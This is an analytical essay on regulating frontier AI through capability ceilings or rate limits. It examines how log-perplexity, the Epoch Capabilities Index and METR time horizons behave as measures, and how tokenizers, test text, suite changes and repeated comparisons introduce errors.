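Log-perplexity seems to give an order without equal steps, which would suit a ceiling better than a speed limit, but the order is also unreliable. OpenAI's figures describe base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the post-training that teaches them to reason at length or use tools. Pachocki lists as one of the measure's weaknesses that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases what a model can do but does not reduce its perplexity.

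Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in log-perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception is GPT-4.5, which had a larger base model and a lower log-perplexity. Among OpenAI's other models, log-perplexity began to fall steeply only with GPT-5.3. The flat stretch is open to some doubt, partly because during those years OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

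If the flat stretch is real, it hides a great deal of progress. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2, at 2.65 in the raw units of their benchmark scale. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year on average, so the gap between the two models is nearly two years of progress. Their formula for converting these units into time horizons gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5.

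Suppose a regulator had adopted a rate limit of 0.03 a year in 2023. GPT-4.5 would have used some of this allowance or even exceeded it. OpenAI's other models until late 2025 would have appeared to use almost none of it, although the reasoning models among them were more capable than GPT-4.5. In 2026 the rule would suddenly have become very strict. GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4's 0.91, but a later model reached 0.76, a fall that would take five years at 0.03 a year.

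A ceiling at 0.88, intended to hold AI at roughly GPT-4's level, would have permitted the reasoning models through GPT-5.2, though probably not GPT-4.5. It would have blocked the much better base models of 2026, which the rate limit would only have delayed. But by then it would already have permitted systems far more capable than GPT-4.

The order in which a scale ranks models also causes problems for a ceiling. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar log-perplexities. Yet Ho and colleagues place GPT-4.5 about a year of frontier progress below GPT-5, and the Pro version of GPT-5.5 is nearly 12 points above GPT-5 on the ECI. A log-perplexity ceiling would have to permit both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 or forbid both, unless it fell in the small gap between them.

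Mowshowitz still considers log-perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He argues that comparison between companies can wait, because the relative path of models within the same family matters most at first. This argument for measuring only change would hold if post-training added the same amount of capability to every base model, because subtracting one reading from the next would then cancel what perplexity omits. But the omitted part grew quickly from 2023 to 2025, so subtraction doesn't remove the error. Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", which leaves room for a measure that detects post-training.

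### What a point on the ECI means

The ECI does detect it, because its benchmarks test finished models. Its steps are also more likely to be equal, though this depends on an assumption about how scores rise. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks in the index. The published method of Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the scale depends on models tested on several of the same benchmarks.

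The unit comes from the S-shaped curve. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,(C - D),$$

where $p$ is the expected score as a fraction. A rise of one point in capability $C$ therefore adds the same amount, $a$, to the logarithm of the odds, whether the model starts low or high. Take a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per ECI point and a difficulty of 140. Models at 140, 150 and 160 should score 50, 73 and 88 per cent. The second 10-point step gains fewer marks than the first, but both multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.7. On a test with the same slope and a difficulty of 160, the same models should score 12, 27 and 50 per cent, and the odds again rise by 2.7 at each step.

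This is why Epoch AI can say that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. That equality depends on how well the curve fits the data. Ho and colleagues chose the curve as the simplest option, and it fits reasonably well, explaining 81 per cent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some benchmarks contain faulty questions that no model can get right. If the highest achievable score on a test is 90 per cent but the curve runs to 100, models near the top will seem to gain less than they really do.

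The spacing between models is also least certain at the frontier. Suppose two models do equally well on everything except one very hard benchmark, again with a slope of 0.1. If one scores 2 per cent and the other 4 per cent, the formula alone would put them 7 points apart, which is the whole yearly allowance in the earlier example. A gap of 2 percentage points in the middle of the range, from 50 to 52 per cent, corresponds to less than 1 point. The actual fit also takes account of the models' other scores, so the effect is smaller, but Ho and colleagues warn that the difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are very uncertain and probably too high because few models have done well on them. This problem affects a ceiling near the frontier, and it affects a rate limit repeatedly, because the hardest tests at the frontier always have the fewest good scores.

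Even with a perfect interval scale of test performance, we wouldn't know how much extra danger or usefulness each point brings. Epoch AI says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. On that conversion, a limit of 7 points a year lets the horizon grow 2.6-fold in a year, whether from 30 minutes to 79 minutes or from 40 hours to 106 hours. Ho and colleagues found that their scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (a perfect fit would be 1). This is evidence that the two measures have compatible units, but not that each unit adds the same amount of risk, since both measures could have the same nonlinear relationship with risk.

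Claims that AI progress has accelerated also need a scale with equal steps. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. If a unit at the later, higher scores represented half as much progress as an earlier one, there would have been no acceleration. The growth of METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, by a factor of about 1.75, so the change probably isn't a quirk of one scale.

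METR made a similar claim about a single developer in November 2026, after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's own benchmark index gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 and cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. A regulator enforcing a speed limit would have to make such judgements routinely, and precisely enough to justify penalties.

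### Doublings and the end of the task suite

Time horizon is based on the hours that skilled people need, a quantity with a true zero and equal steps, so a limit could cap either the hours a developer adds each year or the number of doublings. Early results fairly clearly favour doublings. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR's original study found 50 per cent horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon rose by 5 minutes in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and by 45 minutes in the next two, but the pace in doublings was almost constant, with 7.2 in the first period and 3.3 in the second.

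We also have a reason to expect doublings to matter. Suppose a model working on a long task has a constant chance per hour of making a mistake it can't recover from. To double its horizon, it must halve that chance, whether the horizon starts at one hour or one hundred. Adding a single hour also requires halving the chance if the horizon is one hour, but cutting it by only about 1% if the horizon is a hundred hours. If models learn to notice and fix their own mistakes, later doublings may become easier than earlier ones, and a limit of one doubling a year would then be stricter at some horizons than at others.

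A more immediate problem arises when a model can do nearly every task in the test suite. The curve that METR fits has roughly this form:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big),$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success at a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness. If the model fails most of the long tasks, the data surround the 50 per cent point. If it passes most of them, the point lies beyond the longest task and the curve has to extend past the data.

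Suppose the longest tasks in the suite are ten eight-hour tasks, and results on shorter tasks have fixed the steepness, $\beta$, at 0.7. A model that passes eight of the ten gets a horizon of about 32 hours, and one that passes nine gets about 70 hours. One more success more than doubles the estimate, so a developer could break a limit of one doubling a year by passing one more task. The estimate also depends on the steepness. If $\beta$ were 0.5, eight successes would give a horizon of about 55 hours.

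These errors would also affect a ceiling of one working week, which is beyond the suite's range, but they would matter little for a ceiling of four hours. A model that passes nine out of ten eight-hour tasks is clearly above four hours, and the regulator doesn't need to know by how much. A ceiling requires good tasks of about one length, and testers can spend years preparing them. For a rate limit, they need good tasks at whatever length the frontier has reached, plus a set one step longer, ready before the next model arrives.

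METR has already had to extend its suite. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are much longer and more open-ended than the original ones. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates of how long people would need. If these estimates were 50 per cent too high, a model that moved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones would appear to gain an extra 0.6 of a doubling.

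Longer tasks also tend to need more judgement, which may not improve as fast as coding. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model could therefore have a much shorter horizon for work that requires judgement than for work that a computer can check, and its combined horizon would depend on the suite's mix of tasks.

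In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that this gap is already large and still growing. He finds that the length of real research task OpenAI's systems can handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, when the task length models can handle on the test suite doubles, the length they can handle in real research currently less than doubles. A limit of one doubling a year on the test suite would then slow useful work more than its wording suggests, and a ceiling of one working week would stop models that could not yet do a week of a researcher's job.

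## Comparing measurements between developers

A ceiling that applies to several developers needs calibration, which means adjusting their measurements so that equal scores mean equal capability. Suppose two developers test their own models, and one's scores are 3 points too high on the ECI scale while the other's are 3 points too low. A ceiling of 180 then stops the first developer at a true score of 177 and the second at 183. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the second developer gets five months more progress than the first. A rate limit of 7 points a year seems to treat both alike, because a constant error cancels when the regulator subtracts one reading from the next.

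But a rate limit measured from each developer's own baseline avoids calibration only if the developers use the same unit. If two thermometers have different zeros but both use degrees Celsius, a rule that permits a rise of two degrees allows the same amount of warming on each. If one of them uses degrees Fahrenheit, the rule allows only about half as much warming there.

### Tokenizers and bits per byte

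Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers cut text into tokens differently. The program that does the cutting, the tokenizer, has a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words. If its pieces are longer, it cuts the same text into fewer tokens, and the model has to predict more text each time. The usual correction spreads the model's total loss over bytes instead (a byte is one character of plain English or code), because a text has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer reads it:

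$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token} \,/ \ln 2}{\text{bytes per token}}.$$

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.80 with a tokenizer that averages 4.0 bytes per token, and model B has a loss of 0.88 with one that averages 4.4. Both models come to 0.289 bits per byte, so they predict the text equally well. Yet their losses differ by 0.08, the same gap as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's series. A ceiling that forbids any loss below 0.84 would therefore allow only model B.

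The effect on a rate limit is much smaller. The tokenizer multiplies the loss, so it causes a scale error. If the loss may fall by 0.03 a year, A can improve by 3.75 per cent and B by 3.4 per cent. If the regulator limits the percentage fall instead, the choice of tokenizer has no effect, provided that each developer keeps its current one.

Differences of this size exist among real models. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy tested open models on the same Wikipedia text and restated each result as if the model had used Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer. The Mixtral tokenizer cuts this text into 13.8 per cent more tokens than Llama 3's does. Before the adjustment, Mixtral 8x7B had a perplexity (the exponential of log-perplexity) of 4.10 and seemed clearly better than Google's Gemma 3 27B at 4.74. After the adjustment, Mixtral was at 4.99 and Gemma at 4.90, which reversed their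 order.

Bits per byte makes the same correction without a reference tokenizer, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) argues that it isn't neutral either. The paper uses the example of an untrained model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. If the vocabulary consists of the 256 possible bytes, each token takes 8 bits to encode and the model scores 8 bits per byte. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens averaging 4.4 bytes each, a token takes 17.6 bits to encode, so the model scores 4.0 bits per byte, which is twice as good even though it has learned nothing. Even with two published tokenizers of the same vocabulary size, the scores of untrained models differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

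Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can have all three desirable properties: giving its best score only to the true probabilities of the text, giving equal predictions equal scores, and giving all untrained models the same score. Bits per byte lacks only the last property. A regulator can probably accept this, because any model near a ceiling has been trained.

Their results for trained models matter more. They used models from *TokEval*, a suite for evaluating tokenizers, that had the same design and were trained on the same documents but with 85 different tokenizers. On four benchmarks, they compared each model's bits per byte on the problems and reference answers with its score. The correlations ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, although a good measure should have a strongly negative one. The correlations were weak partly because bits per byte depends on the probability the model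 gives every word in the correct answer, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest. The models' scores also varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would by chance between repeated training runs, so even a good measure would have been unlikely to show a strong correlation.

Comparisons seem more reliable when the models are less similar. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 base models of very different sizes on newly published text. Models with fewer bits per byte strongly tended to score higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Bits per byte can therefore probably separate a strong model from a weak one, but a regulator shouldn't trust it to rank two models with different tokenizers when both are close to a ceiling.

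A regulator also cannot use small models to work out a lasting correction for each tokenizer. In *TokEval* (2026), about one in eight pairs of tokenizers reversed in rank between models of 596 million parameters and models of 1.27 billion.

### Test text and training data

Two developers with the same tokenizer would still get different results if they used different test texts. Tan and colleagues tested models on 14 categories of text and reported compression rates, meaning the encoded size of a text as a percentage of its original size. Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B have almost the same average rate, 6.79 and 6.80 per cent, but Llama uses 7 per cent fewer bits for news and Qwen uses 8 per cent fewer for C++ code. Log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code also fell by 8 per cent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Llama would therefore reach a capability ceiling before Qwen if the ceiling were measured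 on news, but after Qwen if it were measured on C++.

Models are best at predicting the kinds of text they trained on. Pachocki gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data makes their predictions of code a poor measure of their general abilities. He reports results on OpenAI's code anyway because the company relies on those numbers most, and he suggests using general text to compare the older models with modern ones.

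A rate limit doesn't avoid this problem, because the same improvement produces different changes on different texts. Going from Qwen3.5 4B to Qwen3.5 9B, a larger model from the same family, lowers the compression rate by 4.7 per cent on English fiction and by 8.3 per cent on C++. In the RWKV family, an open project with a different architecture, going from 7.2 to 13.3 billion parameters lowers it by 4.0 per cent on fiction and by 8.2 per cent on C++. If a rate limit allowed a fall of up to 6 per cent, a developer that tested on fiction could release the larger model, but one that tested on C++ could not. Developers that measure progress on their own private text therefore use scales with different units as well as different zero points.

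### Test set-up and effort

Even with the same text, the result depends on how the tester runs the model, including how long the passages are. RWKV models carry forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, while Qwen3 8B can access all of it. Tan and colleagues found that the 7.2-billion-parameter RWKV model's compression rate was 0.07 percentage points lower than Qwen's in the second kilobyte of scientific papers, but 0.37 points higher between 16 and 32 kilobytes. Lower rates are better, so a regulator would rank RWKV slightly ahead of Qwen when testing on short passages but clearly behind it when testing on long documents.

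Software adds smaller differences between developers' measurements. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a progress report from a small company that trains coding models, describes faults in some of the standard programs for running open models. Magic had another company, Fireworks, check the probabilities in its own software. Magic also extracted its test documents with a different program from the one it used for training data, because models can learn the quirks of the extraction program. A developer that used the same program for both would get a loss that is slightly too low.

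The largest differences between measurements of finished models may come from how long testers work on their instructions to the model, which tools they provide and how many attempts they allow. Post-training by the developer can also draw out abilities that the base model already had. Magic's figures include an apparent example. On worked solutions to private mathematics problems, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 0.619 bits per byte and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.678, so Nemotron is the better base model by this measure. After post-training, however, DeepSeek solves 65 per cent of a private set of competition problems and Nemotron solves 27 per cent. Magic suspects that Nvidia's post-training was weaker.

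A regulator should treat these two kinds of effort differently. Post-training changes the model, so if Nvidia improved Nemotron's post-training, the gain would be real and should count towards a limit. A tester who writes better instructions only reveals what the model could already do. But a regulator can't tell from a score alone which of the two happened.

### Microsoft's result on OpenAI's test

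Microsoft has made a comparison that avoids most of these differences. After OpenAI published its log-perplexities, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, reported that his company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set. Mowshowitz quotes him as describing this as "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) describes what is presumably the same model under the name MAI-Base-2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Microsoft trained it for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia processors.

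Suleyman says the numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft's model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's and was tested on the same text. If Microsoft's tokenizer had averaged 5 per cent more bytes per token, an equally good model would have scored 0.86 instead of 0.819, which is half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

He also calls Microsoft's access to the evaluation set "a special case", and expects comparisons between companies to need other test data and perhaps measurement in bits per byte. The test text is OpenAI's private code. Microsoft is an unusual competitor because, according to Exame, it owns shares in OpenAI, is its main cloud partner and has a licence to its models until 2032. OpenAI has little reason to give the code to Google or Anthropic, and each additional recipient would make it more likely that some of the text ends up in a model's training data, which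 would ruin it as a test.

Even this comparison still has some mismatches. If OpenAI trains its models on other parts of its own code, those models have an advantage over Microsoft's on this test. The result also covers only base models, and Microsoft had not finished post-training its model in October.

Suleyman made a stronger claim that month. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* relays a Business Insider report that he told employees Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, trained with a quarter of the compute. Outsiders can't check the private comparison behind that claim. "Stronger" and "in the same ballpark" could both be true, and the choice of test may explain the difference. If a ceiling lay between the two models, which company had to stop would depend on that choice.

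### Following one family of models

Mowshowitz wants every major developer to release its perplexity scores now, and argues that comparison between companies can wait. This is a good argument for publication, because if a company's progress suddenly doubles in speed, its own series of scores should show the change whatever the unit, and the company can publish that series without sharing its test data.

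The argument is weaker as a basis for an enforceable limit, because a developer's error may change from one model to the next. The change of tokenizer that casts doubt on the flat stretch in OpenAI's chart came with GPT-4o in May 2024, as t3n's *Merkwürdige GPT-4o-Antworten* reported at the time. If the chart doesn't correct for the change, and the new tokenizer averages 5 per cent more bytes per token on OpenAI's code, then a loss of 0.91 with the new tokenizer corresponds to 0.87 with the old one. The flat stretch would then hide a real fall of 0.04, and none of that progress would count against a rate limit of 0.03 a year. A developer that switched to shorter tokens might appear to break the limit without improving its model.

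OpenAI's more recent models probably share a tokenizer. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, cites an experiment in which the token count was 44,794 for each of seven models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family. OpenAI had not confirmed that the tokenizers were the same. If they are, a new tokenizer can't explain any differences in loss among these models.

A developer can easily correct for a new tokenizer by publishing the average bytes per token next to each loss. A change in training data is harder to correct for. If a developer adds a lot of code to its training mix, its model's loss on a code test may fall much faster than the model improves in general, and no simple conversion separates the two effects. A new architecture causes a similar problem if it helps mainly on long documents and the developer tests on short ones.

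A rate limit also has to specify whose progress it restricts. Suppose the leading developer is at 160 on the ECI, another is at 140, and each may gain 7 points a year. The second developer needs nearly three years to reach the leader's current level, even though reaching it wouldn't make the most capable AI any more capable. It can never catch up while the leader gains the full 7 points each year, and a developer that hasn't built a model yet has no baseline to measure gains from.

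The regulator could avoid this by letting every company go up to 7 points above the best model any company had last year. But this shared limit is a ceiling that moves, and it requires every company's scores to have the same zero point. If the leader's score of 160 is correct and the second company's scores are 3 points too low, the second company can reach a true 170 while the leader has to stop at 167. Basing the limit on the highest of several noisy scores also loosens it. If five equally capable developers have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be 1.2 points too high on average.

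If the regulator instead keeps a separate baseline for each developer, it can't tell how capable any of them is. Suppose two companies each increase their effective compute by 20 per cent a year and publish only an index of it that starts at 100. Their indices are always identical, and both reach 249 after five years. But if one company started at $10^{26}$ operations and the other at $3 \times 10^{26}$, and a dangerous capability appears at $5 \times 10^{26}$, the larger reaches it in about three years and the smaller in about nine.

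### Ways to calibrate

The most direct remedy is for all developers to test on the same held-out text. Tan and colleagues show that this is practical for open models. They collect newly published text for each evaluation, so models are unlikely to have trained on it, and shorten every passage to fit the same token limit under eight tokenizers. For closed models, the developer or a trusted tester would have to run the test. The text could come from a company that isn't a competitor, as when Magic bought private code from start-ups for its own tests.

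Even when developers' models are measured on the same text, the regulator has to decide how much each kind of text should count. Tan and colleagues give their 14 categories equal weight, and ten of them are code or scientific papers. With those weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B tie. If only the four general categories counted, Llama would need 6 per cent fewer bits than Qwen.

Common benchmarks, such as those behind the ECI, avoid the problem of differing tokenizers because they score answers rather than token probabilities. They also capture the effects of post-training. But they are more sensitive to the tester's effort, so scores from companies that run the tests themselves may not be comparable.

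If developers want to keep their test data private, they could all test the same reference model. Each company would run an open model on its own private text and report how far its own model is ahead. This corrects for one company's text being easier than another's, but it doesn't give them a common unit. Two reference models can provide a unit as well, just as the freezing and boiling points of water define the Celsius scale, and as Epoch AI fixes the ECI with two models. If the weaker reference model scores $\ell_1$ on a company's text, the stronger one $\ell_2$ and the company's own model $\ell$, then the position of the company's model is

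$$\frac{\ell_1 - \ell}{\ell_1 - \ell_2}.$$

The weaker reference model is then at 0 and the stronger one at 1. Magic published enough figures to try this with DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro as the reference models. The first three columns of numbers are in bits per byte, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Magic's test text | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | Magic's largest model | Improvement on V4 Pro | Position on the two-model scale |
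|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.206 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 4% | 3.0 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.365 | 0.354 | 0.342 | 3% | 2.1 |
| Computer science papers | 0.450 | 0.437 | 0.400 | 8% | 3.8 |
| Worked mathematics solutions | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.587 | 13% | 3.8 |

Measured against one reference model, Magic's lead ranges from 3 to 13 per cent depending on the text, a factor of four. Using two reference models reduces the variation to less than a factor of two, a large improvement but still far too rough for a limit that permits small steps. The two DeepSeek models are also too close together to define a precise unit, so on private code, rounding alone could put Magic's model between 2.4 and 4.0.

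Reference models further apart would help, but they may have been trained on some of a company's test documents. Magic, for example, can remove its test documents from its own training data but not from DeepSeek's. If a reference model has already seen part of a company's test, it will score too well on that test, and the company's own model will look less advanced than it is.

This method also shows how little calibration a rate limit saves. A company's gain on the two-model scale is

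$$\frac{\ell_{\text{old}} - \ell_{\text{new}}}{\ell_1 - \ell_2}.$$

A rate doesn't depend on the scale's zero, but its unit still depends on both reference models. To give companies with different private tests the same rate limit, the regulator needs the same two reference results it would need for a common ceiling.

Outside evaluators could remove more of the mismatch by testing every company's models on the same private text, with the same settings and the same time spent drawing out each model's abilities, while keeping the text out of every developer's training data. But equal time doesn't guarantee equal results, since testers who know one company's models well may draw more out of them than out of a rival's. The work is also slow. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data to estimate how much the company had sped up, and comparing the whole industry would require similar access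 to every leading developer at about the same time.

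## How errors add up over successive periods

A rate limit that stays in force for years requires a series of comparisons, each starting from the model where the last one ended. Whether the errors cancel or add up depends largely on what the regulator uses as the next starting point, or base.

Take again the limit of 1.75 ECI points a quarter, with independent random errors of 1 point in each reading, and a developer that always grows until its measured gain equals the limit. (With errors this large, a quarterly limit is barely enforceable, but the small steps make the accumulation easy to see.)

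### What becomes the next base

Suppose the regulator keeps the same test throughout, measures each model once and uses that recorded value as the base for the next quarter. The measured gain is $r$ in every period, so after $T$ periods

$$(M_T + e_T) - (M_0 + e_0) = T\,r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad M_T - M_0 = T\,r + e_0 - e_T.$$

Such a sum telescopes. Every reading between the first and the last ends one step and begins the next, so its error is added once and subtracted once, and cancels. The total error has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt2$, or 1.4 points, whether the rule has run for one quarter or forty. If one model is measured a point too low, the developer can go a point further than intended that quarter, but the next step starts from the low reading and is therefore a point shorter.

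Now suppose the regulator measures both models afresh every quarter. There are good reasons to do this, since it keeps a change in the test from looking like progress by the developer. But the total becomes

$$M_T - M_0 = T\,r + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(e'_t - e_{t+1}\right),$$

where $e'_t$ is the error when the regulator tests the older model for the second time. Nothing cancels, because the regulator throws away the low reading that allowed the extra point and replaces it with a new one. The developer keeps the point. The sum contains $2T$ independent errors, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2T}$. After twelve quarters that is 4.9 points, more than eight months of permitted growth.

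If the measurements are biased so that every measured gain is too small by $\delta$, the developer actually gains $r + \delta$ each period, and the total error after $T$ periods is $T\delta$, whichever base the regulator uses. A bias of 0.25 points is a seventh of the permitted step and is hard to detect among random errors of 1 point, but it adds up to 3 points over twelve quarters.

| Quarters | Permitted growth | Random error, one recorded value per model | Random error, both models measured afresh | Bias of 0.25 per comparison |
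|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 12 | 21 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 3 |
| 40 | 70 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 10 |

The random errors in the table are standard deviations, so the true total is as likely to be too low as too high, while the bias always shifts it in the same direction. With fresh measurements, the bias exceeds the random error after $2\sigma^2/\delta^2 = 32$ quarters. In the long run, a steady drift in the test causes as much error under a rate limit as under a ceiling that nobody recalibrates. The rate limit looked better in the single-period comparison only because the drift had accumulated for just one period.

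How much the accumulation matters depends on what the limit is for. As a share of permitted growth, the random error with fresh measurements falls from 81 per cent after one quarter to 13 per cent after forty, so the average pace becomes more accurate the longer the rule runs. But the error in the level grows, reaching 8.9 points after ten years, or about fifteen months of permitted growth. That is a large error if a dangerous capability appears at a particular level and people are trying to prepare for it.

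Giving both models the same questions helps here too. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the total error with fresh measurements is $\sigma\sqrt{2T(1-\rho)}$. For $\rho = 0.9$, this is 1.5 points after twelve quarters. For the first ten periods, fresh measurements with this correlation are more precise than recorded values with independent errors, and after that they are less precise.

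A regulator can also make the problem worse by resetting the base too often. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If the base moved with every new model, and this led to one comparison a month, the regulator would make 36 comparisons in three years instead of 12. If the errors were independent, the total error would reach 8.5 points.

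### Counting from a fixed starting point

Instead of moving the base, the regulator can always count from the first reading:

$$\hat M_t \le \hat M_0 + r\,t.$$

This is a ceiling that rises by $r$ every period. If a developer always grows to the limit and the test never changes, this ceiling is the same as the rate limit with recorded values, as the telescoping sum shows. The two forms of limit therefore differ only in where the regulator sets the base. A constant offset still cancels when the base is fixed.

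Fixed and moving bases give different limits when a developer falls behind. If its models don't improve for a year, the developer can gain 8.75 points in the following quarter under a fixed base, because the unused allowance carries over, but only 1.75 under a moving base. The difference would have been large for log-perplexity. Under a limit of 0.03 a year counted from GPT-4's 0.91 in 2023, OpenAI could have released a model at 0.76 in 2028. If the base had moved to GPT-5.2, which was still close to 0.91 at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had to wait until the end of 2030.

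So a fixed base controls the level better than a moving base but is worse at controlling sudden jumps. People who want a speed limit because they fear sudden jumps would probably want the moving base, or both rules.

A fixed base also works better when readings are missing, because it needs only the first and the latest. Such gaps are common. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures, listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. But the starting model must remain comparable with the latest for as long as the rule lasts, which becomes difficult once the test changes.

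### When the test has to change

METR released its first time-horizon data in March 2025 and replaced the task suite in January 2026. By February, METR (2026) was already calling the new suite nearly saturated, meaning models could do almost all of it. Since May, METR has warned on its page of current figures that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The update by Kinniment and colleagues followed in November. Each version lasted about ten months, so a rule that ran for a decade might need a dozen new versions.

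Suppose a regulator uses recorded values for as long as a test lasts and, when the test changes, measures the newest model on the new test to get a new base. The errors telescope within the life of each test but not across the join. After $K$ replacements, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(K+1)}.$$

The accumulated error is 1.4 points if the test is never replaced and 2.8 points if it is replaced three times in three years. If the test is replaced at every step, the error is the same as if both models were measured afresh each time.

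A ceiling also needs links, because someone has to restate it in the units of each new test. If the regulator does this by measuring one model on both the old and new tests, each replacement adds two more errors. After $K$ replacements, the ceiling has a random error of $\sigma\sqrt{2K+1}$, in addition to any offset. After three replacements, the random error is 2.6 points, and the ceiling has only a tiny advantage over the rate limit. A law could avoid the chain of links by defining the ceiling as the level of a named model, which testers could run again on every new test.

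METR's move to the January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, shows what a real link looks like. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. It then estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The changes for seven of them, in order of release, were:

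| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

The old value for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours and 49 minutes, was the highest METR had ever recorded, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A five-hour ceiling would have allowed the model in December 2025 and forbidden it at the end of January, although the model had not changed.

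Under a rate limit, the outcome depends on which readings the regulator compares. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 2.1-fold on the old suite and 1.5-fold on the new one. If a rule had allowed one doubling between these two models, the result would have been a narrow breach on the old suite and clear compliance on the new one. If the regulator had kept the old value for GPT-5 and measured only Claude Opus 4.5 on the new suite, the measured growth would have been 2.3-fold. The new estimates mostly lie within METR's old confidence intervals, which for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to 21 hours, so a penalty would have depended on statistically unsurprising differences.

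The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. A limit on doublings would have been unaffected if every estimate had changed by the same proportion, but the uneven change shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A limit of two doublings a year therefore went from 9 per cent below the trend to 28 per cent below it, though the limit itself had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

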